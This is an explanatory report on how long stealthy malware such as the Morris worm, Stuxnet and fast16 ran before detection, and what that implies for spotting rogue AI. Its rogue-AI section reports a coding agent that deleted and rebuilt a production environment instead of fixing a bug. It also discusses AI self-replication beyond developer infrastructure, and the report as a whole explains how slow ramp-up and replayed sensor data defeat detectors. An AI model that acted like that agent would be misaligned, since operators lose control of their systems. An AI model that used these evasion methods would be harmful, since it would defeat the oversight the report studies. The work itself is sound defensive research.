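# How long new and stealthy malware ran before anyone understood it, and what that suggests for detecting rogue AI

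## What a discovery lag is and how it is measured

Malware is software that does things on a computer that the owner has not agreed to, such as copying files, damaging equipment or giving an outsider control. Some malware attracts attention almost at once. Administrators noticed the Morris worm within hours when it spread across the early internet in November 1988. Other malware runs for years. The core components of fast16, a sabotage program, date from 2005, but nobody had publicly described it before *fast16* (2026), a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The discovery lag is the time from the start of an attack to its recognition. It determines how long an attacker can work undisturbed, and it bears on the newer question of how long an AI system acting outside human control might go unnoticed.

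A few terms recur in the cases. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. IEEE's *Worm* explains that a virus, by contrast, has to attach itself to another program or file to travel. A backdoor is hidden code that lets an outsider control a system. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker knows of it or has a fix. In a supply-chain compromise, the attack reaches its victims through software or updates they trust, so people who install every update promptly may be among the first infected.

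### The dates of an attack

A discovery lag is the time between two dates, and a figure for it means little unless the reader knows which two. The start is the first hostile or unauthorised action, as investigators later reconstruct it. The first alarm is the first time a person or tool registered something odd, whether or not anyone followed it up. Recognition comes when someone realises that the oddity is an attack or a runaway program rather than a local fault. The trigger is the observation that leads to recognition. Understanding comes later, when investigators know how the program works, what it was for and how far it spread. Public disclosure may come before understanding or long after it. A missed signal is any alarm or trace that people saw or stored before recognition but explained away, closed or never read.

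In an invented case, an intruder installs a program on a company's file server on 3 March 2021. Six days later an employee complains that the server is slow. A technician restarts it, the complaints stop, and he closes the ticket. On 14 June 2023 a colleague investigating a full disk finds an unfamiliar program sending files abroad and reports a break-in. By 30 August investigators know what the program does and which machines it reached, and on 12 January 2024 the company tells the public. The company's logs go back only 90 days. The same intruder also enters a second company on 5 June 2023, and that company finds the program on 16 June after a warning from the first.

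| Measured from | Measured to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First alarm | 6 days |
| Start | Recognition | 833 days |
| Start | Understanding | 910 days |
| Start | Public disclosure | 1,045 days |
| Oldest surviving log entry | Recognition | 90 days |
| Start at the second company | Recognition there | 11 days |

The discovery lag is 833 days. The six-day figure makes the company's detection look better than it was, since nobody acted on the complaint, and the 90-day figure reflects its storage policy. The 11 days at the second company are dwell time, the security industry's term for how long an intruder is in one victim's network before detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median dwell time of 14 days for 2025. A program can have a dwell time that short at most of its victims and still have run for years before anyone anywhere recognised it.

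Research on zero-days needs a different set of dates because it follows a flaw rather than a victim. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) distinguish the dates when a flaw is introduced, first exploited, discovered by the vendor, and publicly disclosed, as well as when antivirus signatures are released, when a patch is released, and when the last machines are patched. They measure the length of a zero-day attack from first exploitation to public disclosure. In most cases, it is impossible to establish whether the attackers or the vendor found the flaw first.

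### Reconstructing the start

Investigators nearly always have to infer when a stealthy attack began from evidence recorded for other purposes. The most direct evidence is in logs, the records computers keep of logins, connections and errors, but many organisations delete these on a schedule. In Mandiant's cases, intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted an average of 393 days. Logs are kept for 90 days as standard, so victims could not tell how the intruder had got in. Some intruders also wipe the logs or disguise their changes to files, so Mandiant advises companies to forward logs immediately to a central store, where they survive even if the intruder controls the machine that produced them.

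A malicious file usually carries a date. The compiler that turns source code into a Windows program writes the time into the file's header, but nothing ensures that this time is accurate. To test its reliability, *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the compile dates of about 2.9 million Windows files, half of them malicious, with the dates they first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products. Only 22% of the files held back for testing had a compile date within 30 days of that first sighting. Across the whole collection, the median gap was about 204 days for harmless files and 3,157 days, more than eight years, for malicious ones.

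Some of this is forgery. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, reports that the Lazarus Group copied the timestamps of the Windows calculator and Paint programs onto files it planted. A good deal is also accidental. Borland Delphi, an older programming tool, corrupts the compile date by default, and some build systems replace the date with a fixed marker so that the same code always produces an identical file. Raff and Kapoor flagged a date as obviously bad if it was zero, implausibly early or late, or shared by at least a thousand files. In their training data, 45% of malicious files and 24% of harmless ones had such dates, so a strange date is weak evidence of bad intent.

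Another difficulty is that an old date may be true. In one of Raff and Kapoor's statistical models, the probability that a compile date is truthful falls to effectively zero once the gap to the first sighting exceeds a year. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fast16 file has a creation timestamp of 30 August 2005, and Anti-Abuse gives the date of its upload to VirusTotal as 8 October 2016. Such a rule would dismiss the 2005 date as false, but SentinelLABS also places the program's core components in 2005. Filters that work well on millions of ordinary files can therefore fail on the long-hidden programs that investigators most want to date.

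Domain registrations give a further clue. Malware often contacts a server that the attacker controls, and public records show when someone registered the server's domain name. An early version of Stuxnet, the sabotage program discovered in 2010, used four such servers. Symantec, the antivirus company that analysed it, found that their domains dated from 2005. But a registration shows preparation, and the attack may follow much later or never. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Version 0.5 Targeted Crucial Valves that Feed Uranium Hexafluoride Gas* dates the registration of one server to November 2005 and adds that Symantec could not say when the program began to circulate. Domains can also change hands. An unrelated party has since registered some of Stuxnet's, so an investigator who looked only at the current registration would get the wrong year.

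An upload to an archive such as VirusTotal is harder for an attacker to backdate, because the archive records the date. But that date shows only that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor, both of the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that existed for months or years without entering any such service. Recent sightings can also mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of how researchers assemble collections of Android malware, confirmed with industry partners that old malware still circulates years after it first appears. An apparently new attack may therefore be an old program that someone has republished.

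A published discovery lag can grow long after the malware is discovered, because even a firmly dated file may not be the earliest version. UPI (2013) reported that the known versions of Stuxnet ran from 1.001 (June 2009) to 1.101 (April 2010), and that gaps in the numbering suggested there were others. Symantec then found version 0.5 in a routine search of its own malware database. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* says that someone had submitted that version to a scanning service in November 2007, and that further versions exist but nobody has recovered them. The find moved the date of the earliest known sample back by 19 months.

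Retrospective search means going back through stored logs or samples once one knows what to look for, and Bilge and Dumitras showed that it can work on a large scale. They started from published flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked for those files in Symantec's record of programs downloaded on 11 million customers' computers. If a file appeared in the record before its flaw was disclosed, they counted it as a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, measured from the first recorded download to public disclosure. Because the download record began only in February 2008, an attack already under way by then looks shorter than it was, and Bilge and Dumitras advise treating the durations as lower bounds. Their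 method also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including attacks through web pages and malware that changes its own form.

### Pattern matching and anomaly detection

All of this concerns attacks that someone eventually recognised. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a draft for NIST, the US standards agency, describes the two main ways that tools meant to detect attacks earlier work.

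Pattern matching compares files, messages or network traffic with a list of signatures of known threats. One example in the guide is a signature for an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. The method is simple and very effective against threats already on the list. If the attacker renames the attachment freepics2.exe, a signature that looks for the old name no longer matches. A wholly new program matches nothing, because nobody can write its signature until someone has recognised and analysed it. Pattern matching can therefore spare later victims a long lag, but it does very little for the first. Basic signature tools also examine each event in isolation, so they miss an attack of several steps if no single step is clearly hostile.

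An anomaly detection tool monitors a network or machine for a training period of days or weeks and builds a profile of normal activity, for instance that email takes up 13% of traffic during working hours. It raises an alert when activity departs far enough from that profile. Because this doesn't require anyone to have seen the malware before, a new worm that occupies the processor, sends large numbers of emails and opens many connections will stand out even on its first day.

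A quieter program may not stand out. If it is already running during the training period, the tool may include its behaviour in the profile of normal activity. If the profile updates itself, an attacker can start with a little activity and increase it so slowly that each step looks ordinary. A fixed profile prevents this but goes out of date as the network changes. Intruders can also avoid using unusual software. Some of those who stayed longest in Mandiant's cases relied on legitimate passwords and built-in administrative tools, and worked from devices at the edge of the network that do not run the usual monitoring software.

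The guide also describes a third method, which checks whether traffic follows the rules of its communication protocol. This method requires a lot of computing power and cannot detect an attack that follows those rules.

False alarms are the other difficulty. A large file transfer that happens once a month for maintenance can trigger an alert because it never occurred during the tool's training period. Scarfone and Mell note that analysts often struggle to work out why an alert appeared and whether it is genuine, and that tuning a tool to miss fewer attacks usually makes it raise more false alarms. This partly explains why people miss real signals. The technician who closed the ticket about the slow server had a reasonable explanation that would have been right on most days.

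### Rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system acting in the world outside the control of its developer or operator. The more common term in the literature is "loss of control", though sources differ on how much control must be lost for the term to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves it for a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. "Rogue" is broader and also covers an agent that acts outside its operator's control for two days before the operator stops it.

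Human misuse of AI is a separate matter from rogue AI. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI systems, treats an AI that a person directs to do harm as a tool and the person as the attacker. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also distinguishes AI worms that people release from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The two might look much the same in a victim's logs.

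Researchers consult the history of malware because it is a long record of programs that ran on other people's machines without permission, often with the dates when they started and were noticed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies copying itself beyond its developer's infrastructure as a step that would make a rogue AI harder to control. An AI that did this would leave traces in the same kinds of logs as malware and face the same kinds of detection tools.

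The start of a discovery lag is harder to date for an AI agent than for malware, because an operator usually installs the agent on purpose. In a December 2025 incident that Bollinger and colleagues describe, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Any lag in that case starts with the deletion, not on the day the agent went into service. If control is lost gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects in its *Q&A* (2026), there may be no single action to count from.

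Recognition, too, can come in two steps, first that an attack is under way and then that no human is directing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a crisis exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, with participants playing senior US security officials. The players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and learned about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. That week was scripted, so it is not an estimate of a real delay. The exercise still shows why the second step matters, because the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

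## The Morris worm, 1988: noticed in hours, understood in days

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the internet, which was then a research network of about 60,000 computers. Administrators at several sites noticed it the same night, and by the next morning people all over the United States were trying to remove it. The New York Times soon named its author as Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. Many people at the time called it a virus although, unlike a virus, it did not attach itself to other programs.

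### How the worm spread

The worm ran only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers that used the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system or a close relative. It could reach a new machine in four ways.

One way in was through sendmail, the program that handled email on most of these computers. Sendmail had a debugging mode for testing mail delivery that let a sender put a command in place of the recipient's name. The worm switched this mode on, put its starter code in the body of a message, and gave a command that ran the body as a program. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, notes that Berkeley and Sun both shipped sendmail with the mode enabled, and that several people had reported this to Berkeley during an earlier release.

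The worm also got in through the finger service, which answered requests for details about a user, such as a full name or telephone number. The finger program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra 24 overwrote the address where the computer was to continue when the program finished. The computer then ran instructions that the worm had placed inside the request. This worked only on VAXes. On a Sun, the request crashed the finger program instead.

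The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept an encrypted form of every password in a file that any user could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without causing any failed logins. It tried the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, the user's own names, a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half their passwords, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), by a Purdue University computer scientist who helped coordinate the response. Because people reuse passwords, a correct guess often opened the same person's accounts on other machines.

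Finally, administrators and users could list machines they trusted, whose users could then log in without a password. The worm read these lists and tried to get into the machines on them, since those machines often trusted the infected one in return.

Whichever route worked, the worm then compiled a 99-line starter program on the new machine, which connected back to the old machine and fetched the rest of the worm. The worm ran under the name "sh", the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter. It deleted its files once it had read them into memory, and every three minutes or so it replaced itself with a fresh process, so that no single process seemed to run for long. Eichin and Rochlis thought that even a diligent system manager would probably overlook many such short-lived processes. The worm destroyed no data and had no code for doing so.

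### Why it was loud

Morris had included a check meant to limit the number of copies on each machine. A new copy looked for one already running there. If it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to stop. But one copy in seven skipped the check and took no part in later ones, so nothing in the program would ever remove it. Spafford suggests that this may have been a defence against administrators who might plant a fake copy to make the real ones quit.

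Although only one copy in seven skipped the check, these copies accumulated. A computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts through the finger service between midnight and 7:30 am. If they had all succeeded, about 32 copies would have skipped the check and kept running, even with the rest of the mechanism working perfectly.

The rest did not work well either. In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley worked out from the reconstructed code that a copy that lost the toss carried on for at least 15 minutes, long enough to attack eight or more other machines. A new copy also had no record of which machines its parent had infected, so it would attack the parent's machine again. Eichin and Rochlis note that when several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, only one could listen for newcomers and the others kept running unchecked. A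 heavily loaded machine could also be too slow to complete the check in time, so the more copies a machine was running, the more likely the next one was to survive.

Seeley worked at the University of Utah, where staff recorded the effect on the computer science department's main machine. The worm arrived at 11:49 pm Eastern time. The load average, roughly the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 at 12:21 am and 16 at 1:01 am. At 1:06 am, 77 minutes after the infection, the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and nobody could use it. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies at 1:20 am. By 1:41 am new copies had pushed the load to 27, and at 1:49 am he shut the machine down.

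### The first night

The published chronologies disagree in places, partly because the night's events took place in several time zones. Seeley gives Pacific times, which are three hours behind Eastern, and a few entries in other chronologies look like Pacific times miscopied as Eastern.

The earliest traces are in Cornell's mail logs. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, found that someone had tested the sendmail attack there from 19 to 28 October and stepped up the testing on 29 October. Cornell staff noticed unusual messages in the logs and passed them to Berkeley, but Eichin and Rochlis do not say when. The MIT Media Lab also logged nine connection errors between 26 October and the afternoon of 2 November, of a kind the worm later caused in large numbers, but Eichin and Rochlis assume these were ordinary faults.

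The worm's launch time is still in doubt. Cornell's logs show it starting at 5:01:59 pm on 2 November and infecting a second Cornell machine at 5:04 pm. But two Harvard researchers, Paul Graham and Cliff Stoll, believed that it started at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Seeley reports that worm files on prep, a public machine there, dated from about 9 pm Eastern. A friend of Morris also put the launch at about 9 pm, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Spreading a Virus* (1988).

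Evidence that might have settled the question is missing. System logging on prep had been broken for two weeks, and its record of logins for that evening disappeared the next morning. Spafford's chronology has the worm reaching the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 pm, which would rule out a 9 pm launch. But Seeley gives 6:24 pm Pacific for RAND, or 9:24 pm Eastern, so Spafford's 6:30 is probably a Pacific time that nobody converted to Eastern. The 9 pm launch therefore seems more likely, with the five o'clock run as a last test.

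The earliest infection outside Cornell that Eichin and Rochlis had seen reported was at Stanford, at about 9 pm. At about 10 pm Pascal Chesnais, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, found that his programs were running very slowly. He and his colleagues thought the cause was "a local runaway program" and killed the processes. The machines recovered, and the group went out for ice cream.

At 10:04 pm the worm reached a gateway machine at Berkeley, where Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon noticed the unusual load. Peter Yee, who was also there, recalled in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* that the computers were "getting slower and slower". He told The Wall Street Journal that software monitoring the incoming mail had also sent alerts about unusual commands. By 11:40 pm the Berkeley group had worked out two of the ways the worm spread, through sendmail and through trusted machines, and had begun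 switching off services.

The worm reached Princeton at 10:34 pm, and nobody noticed for almost an hour and a half. Then Victor Dukhovni, a programmer who had connected from home to run a backup, found the system slow and full of programs he didn't recognise. The Media Lab researchers came back at about midnight to find their machines sluggish again. By 2:30 am they had traced the trouble to email and disconnected from the rest of MIT.

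Yee posted the first public warning at 2:28 am on Thursday to a mailing list for network specialists. He wrote that an "Internet virus" was attacking Berkeley, San Diego, Stanford, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center.

A more useful warning followed at 3:34 am on Thursday. Morris had telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message to the same list. It gave three steps for stopping the worm and pointed to the flaw in the finger service, which nobody fighting the worm had yet identified. But the message had to pass through a mail relay that was off the network for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 26 hours, but the mail headers they print show that the message reached MIT at 5:59 am on Saturday, more than 50 hours after it left Harvard. The MIT team first read it that afternoon, when they caught up on their mail.

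At about 4 am Richard Basch of MIT saw a single error message about a full system table. He was busy with coursework and ignored it. Four hours later he found many more, along with logins from accounts that should have been deleted long before.

Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix at 5:58 am, which disabled sendmail's debugging command. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler. This would block every route of infection, because the worm had to compile itself on each new machine.

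Spafford was among those who could not read this advice when it came. At 7:30 am he found Purdue's machines so overloaded that he could not open his mail, assumed an earlier hardware fault had recurred, and asked for a restart. He read Bostic's message at 8:18 am and forwarded it to mailing lists and more than 30 administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then.

The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) reports that the operators monitoring the military part of the internet saw no sign of an attack until people telephoned them early on Thursday. On their monitors the worm's spread looked like "routine host activity", and it was not unusual for a few machines to go down.

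### From recognition to understanding

Bostic's sendmail fix blocked only one of the worm's ways into a machine. Staff at Lawrence Livermore tried it on a VAX, reconnected the machine and saw it reinfected. At 2:50 pm, staff at Purdue found the same thing on their own patched machines.

Edward Wang at Berkeley had already found the reason, the finger attack, at about 8 am on Thursday. He emailed Karels about it, but Karels did not see the message for at least 12 hours. Around 6 pm Ron Hoffmann at MIT noticed an attack coming from a machine that everyone had thought immune because its sendmail was safe. The worm was running there under the user name "nobody", and the only network service that used that name was finger. Hoffmann's colleague Bill Sommerfeld guessed how the flaw worked and wrote a harmless program that exploited it. Two programmers at Purdue made the same discovery at about the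 same time, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university.

Bostic posted a fix for finger at 10:18 pm, some 14 hours after Wang's email and almost 19 after Sudduth's warning. Berkeley had had an earlier chance to close the hole. In May 1988 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, apparently broke in through a similar flaw in a different finger program. An administrator there saw that Berkeley's version had the same weakness and wrote to Berkeley, but Seeley reports that nobody at Berkeley realized how serious it was.

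The defenders' own precautions caused some of the delay. When word spread that the worm travelled by email, many sites turned off their mail. This left the worm's other routes open and cut administrators off from messages explaining how to close them. The links between the military and research parts of the internet were down from 11:30 am on Thursday until 11 am on Friday. Los Alamos National Laboratory did not receive its first patch until Thursday evening. Spafford's 8:18 am message reached the University of Maryland at 9 pm.

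Complete disconnection stopped the worm, and it may have been the sensible choice for a site with no Unix expert. But it also disrupted other people's mail, because some of these sites relayed it. MIT and Berkeley, which did much of the analysis, stayed connected throughout.

On Thursday evening two MIT students, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, found the network address of a Berkeley computer called ernie inside the program. It looked as if the worm might be reporting to someone, and for a while the MIT team thought they could see messages going to ernie and replies coming back. Tim Shepard, a graduate student, had stored hundreds of megabytes of network records that morning from a part of MIT with infected machines. He searched them and found no unusual traffic to ernie. The code later showed that about one copy in 15 was supposed to send ernie a single byte, but a programming error kept anything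 from leaving the machine. It remained unclear whether Morris meant to collect reports there or to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

To find out what else the worm did, the teams decompiled it, translating its machine code back into source code that a person can read. MIT's serious effort began after midnight on Thursday and ended at about 5 am on Friday, and Berkeley finished at about 9 am. The MIT team also infected a workstation separated from the main network and used a second one to record what the worm tried to attack. By Friday morning they knew that it was not built to destroy data, but they still did not know why it had spread so fast.

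Understanding the worm took longer. According to the draft analysis that the MIT team brought to a meeting at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November, a copy of the worm checked for other copies only one time in 15. By February 1989 Eichin and Rochlis had the correct account, in which a copy skipped the check one time in seven. Berkeley had a complete, commented source version on 11 November.

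Participants at the meeting concluded that an informal network of Unix experts had stopped the worm, and they recommended a permanent centre to coordinate the response to the next attack. After a separate break-in at the end of November, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University.

### The figure of 6,000 machines

The worm is often said to have infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. The number comes from a television interview late on Thursday evening, when James Bruce and Jeff Schiller of MIT told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000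 machines.

Four days later The Wall Street Journal gave 6,000 as a fact. In June 1989 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, wrote in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* that the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 machines. In 1991 Spafford put the share of machines infected at less than 5%, which would be under 3,000. His 2003 paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, based on other people's estimates. The true figure was probably in the thousands, but the sources do not support anything more exact.

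### The dates and the lags

The table counts from 2 November, when the worm itself began to spread, and uses both of the disputed launch times for that day. It does not count from the earlier tests because those were a person trying out an attack. If the tests count as hostile actions, the start was 19 October and the discovery lag was two weeks.

| Event | Eastern time | After a 5:02 pm start | After a 9 pm start |
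|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm: slow machines at the MIT Media Lab | Wednesday, about 10 pm | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Recognition: Berkeley identifies two routes of attack | Wednesday, 11:40 pm | 6.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| First public warning | Thursday, 2:28 am | 9.4 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Fix for the finger service | Thursday, 10:18 pm | 29 hours | 25 hours |
| MIT finishes decompiling the worm | Friday, about 5 am | 36 hours | 32 hours |

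The first alarm may have come slightly earlier, since the National Computer Security Center's chronology lists Stanford and RAND as detecting the worm at 9 pm, though it does not record what anyone there saw. Berkeley staff may also have recognized the attack somewhat before 11:40 pm, since they must have suspected one before they could work out its routes.

The defenders' understanding of the worm is harder to date than its discovery. They knew most of how it worked after a day and a half and the rest within weeks, but they never established precisely how far it had spread. Spafford wrote in 1991 that the motive "remains a mystery".

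### Whether a quieter worm would have lasted longer

People at the Media Lab, at Princeton and, by Spafford's account, at Berkeley first noticed the worm because it overloaded their computers. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that reinfection drove up the load and so led to the worm's discovery. A worm with a working limit on its copies might have stayed hidden much longer. Morris's friend told The Wall Street Journal that Morris had planned a slowly replicating program that would scarcely be detectable, but that a last-minute mistake spoiled the plan.

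A good deal of evidence supports the inference. A single copy put little strain on a machine because it spent much of its time asleep between attacks. Machines with many copies also infected others faster, so a worm that limited its copies on each machine would have spread more slowly and troubled fewer sites at once. In most places, the traces it left in logs did not raise an alarm by themselves. The University of Pennsylvania, which had no machines the worm could infect, discovered only later from its logs that the worm had made 210 attempts over 12 hours. The October tests at Cornell used the same sendmail trick without overloading anything, and none of the chronologies mentions an alarm before 2 November.

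But some signals had nothing to do with load. Berkeley's mail software sent its alerts about strange commands within minutes of the infection. SRI International, a research institute in California, reported that unusual commands and excess audit records had revealed the worm on its machines, although SRI had also heard from other sites that night. Hoffmann found the finger attack because the worm tried to log into a router. A limited worm would still have produced such signals, because it too would have had to try machines without knowing whether it could infect them. The Berkeley case can't show how long the alerts alone would have taken to lead anyone to the worm, because the machines there slowed down at about the same time.

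It is also unclear what a correct limit would have been. Seeley points out that the weak controls may have been deliberate, a compromise between spreading quickly and keeping the load low enough to avoid detection. He hoped to learn more by simulating them. If he is right, the worm Morris intended would also have slowed machines down, but later.

A worm limited to one copy per machine would probably have gone unnoticed for longer at most sites, perhaps for days. It would have been much less likely to go unnoticed for years, because the Morris worm attacked every machine it could find, including many it could not infect, and some of those belonged to people who kept detailed logs and read them.

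## Stuxnet: years of sabotage before its discovery in 2010

Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by taking over the industrial controllers that ran them. It existed by November 2007, but nobody outside the operation is known to have recognised it until June 2010, when a small antivirus company in Belarus investigated some crashing computers. Most researchers and journalists believe the United States and Israel built it. They long regarded it as the first cyber-weapon, though fast16 dates from 2005, the year work on Stuxnet seems to have begun.

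### A plant where centrifuges broke anyway

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder with a rotor that spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. At Natanz, Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and divided each cascade into 15 stages. Nearly all the centrifuges were IR-1s, a model based on a European design from around 1970. Iran never managed to run the IR-1 reliably, according to the study *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, led one of the main investigations of Stuxnet.

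Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke, and by building a protection system that kept a cascade running when some of them failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves isolated it from its neighbours so technicians could replace it. If a stage lost several centrifuges and its pressure rose, an exhaust valve released the excess gas. The control room's screens showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Grey dots appear in official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, which suggests to Langner that the staff considered them routine. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in store.

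A saboteur who broke a few more centrifuges could therefore expect the staff to replace them and carry on. The Iranians knew that sabotage was possible. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, told the podcaster Jack Rhysider that about 150 centrifuges in a pilot plant at Natanz went out of control in 2006, after ten days of normal running. The Iranians eventually traced the trouble to tampered-with power supplies from Turkey, but with Stuxnet, they had no tampered part to find.

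### The valve attack and the speed attack

The controllers at Natanz were small Siemens industrial computers that read sensors and operated valves and motors. Engineers programmed them from Windows computers using Siemens software called Step 7. Stuxnet infected the Windows computers. When an engineer used one to program a controller of the right kind, Stuxnet added its own code to the controller. The attackers could not count on an internet connection inside the plant, so Stuxnet carried everything it needed for the sabotage.

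Version 0.5, the earliest known, attacked the protection system. Symantec reconstructed its routine step by step:

1. The code waited, typically for about 30 days, until the cascades had been running steadily.
2. It recorded the signals from the plant's sensors and valves for 21 seconds. During the attack it replayed this recording in a loop, so that both the operators and the plant's own control program received normal readings.
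3. It closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in up to six cascades but left those in the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing in and could not get out.
4. It waited until the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its normal value or a time limit ran out, which could take about two hours.
5. It opened most of the larger valves, blocked any attempt to change the settings for about seven minutes, and went back to waiting.

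The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* counts 110 closed-off centrifuges out of the 164 in a cascade and estimates how the pressure would affect the rest. The gas at the wall of an IR-1 rotor is normally at a pressure of about 20 to 30 torr, and at room temperature it turns solid at about 130 torr. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, so some of the gas could have frozen onto the spinning rotor.

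Langner doubts that the attackers wanted the gas to solidify, because that would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the code monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges closely so that it could stop the attack before that happened. The extra stress would then have made rotors fail early, often when no attack was under way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought* reports that the same institute judged that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

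The versions released from June 2009 attacked different controllers, which governed the speed of the motors. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes the cycle. The code first monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (turns per second). It then raised the speed to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes before restoring normal operation for about 27 days. Next, over 50 minutes, it slowed the motors to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and brought them back up to 1,064 hertz. After another 27 days the cycle began again. Excessive speed strains a rotor, and slowing it down and speeding it up makes it pass through speeds at which it vibrates and may break.

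Langner, whose team discovered that Stuxnet replayed recorded data, says it did so only during the valve attack, though many accounts say it also did so during the speed attack. During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's control program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its figures from that memory would have kept showing the last speed before the attack, which would have looked correct because the speed was supposed to be constant. It is not certain that the operators had such a screen.

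Stuxnet also hid its code from engineers. If someone used an infected computer to inspect a controller's program, Stuxnet returned clean copies of the parts it had changed and left out the parts it had added.

The disguise was imperfect. Langner writes that an experienced engineer would eventually have noticed that the control program stopped for up to an hour. Staff in the cascade hall could also have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a halt if they had taken off their ear protection. But they would first have needed a reason to suspect the speed, and a rotor breaking in the weeks between two attacks did not give them one.

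### The versions and their dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Registration of a server that version 0.5 later contacted |
| 15 November 2007 | An unidentified person submits version 0.5 to VirusTotal |
| 11 January 2009 | Version 0.5 stops contacting its servers |
| 22 June 2009 | Compile date of version 1.001 |
| 23 June 2009 | First recorded infection with version 1.001 |
| 4 July 2009 | Version 0.5 stops spreading |
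| 1 March 2010 | Compile date of version 1.100 |
| 23 March 2010 | First recorded infection with version 1.100 |
| 14 April 2010 | Compile date of version 1.101 |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, the Belarusian company, reports the malware |
| 16 July 2010 | Microsoft warns its customers of the main Windows flaw involved |

The dates for the later versions are fairly firm, because each copy of Stuxnet contained a log of the computers it had infected on its way, with the time of each infection. Symantec cautions that some of those computers may have had the wrong time. Version 0.5 is harder to date because most of its code has compile dates from around 2001, which Symantec considers unreliable. Its timeline is therefore based mainly on the server and the upload.

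Nobody has published the date version 0.5 reached Natanz. Zetter told Rhysider that the attackers released it sometime in 2007. The introduction to an excerpt from her book puts the first release "a year or so" before June 2009, which would be mid-2008.

### What people saw before June 2010

The sample on VirusTotal was the earliest chance to find Stuxnet. Antivirus companies could examine it from November 2007, but Langner writes that none of them understood it. The file didn't exploit any flaw in Windows, and it looked like an ordinary Step 7 project, or at worst a pirated one. Its only oddity was that it lacked a copyright notice and licence terms. To recognise it, an analyst would have had to know industrial controllers well and be looking for sabotage, which hardly anyone imagined at the time. It is not known why the person submitted the file, so it is unclear whether they were trying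 to raise an alarm.

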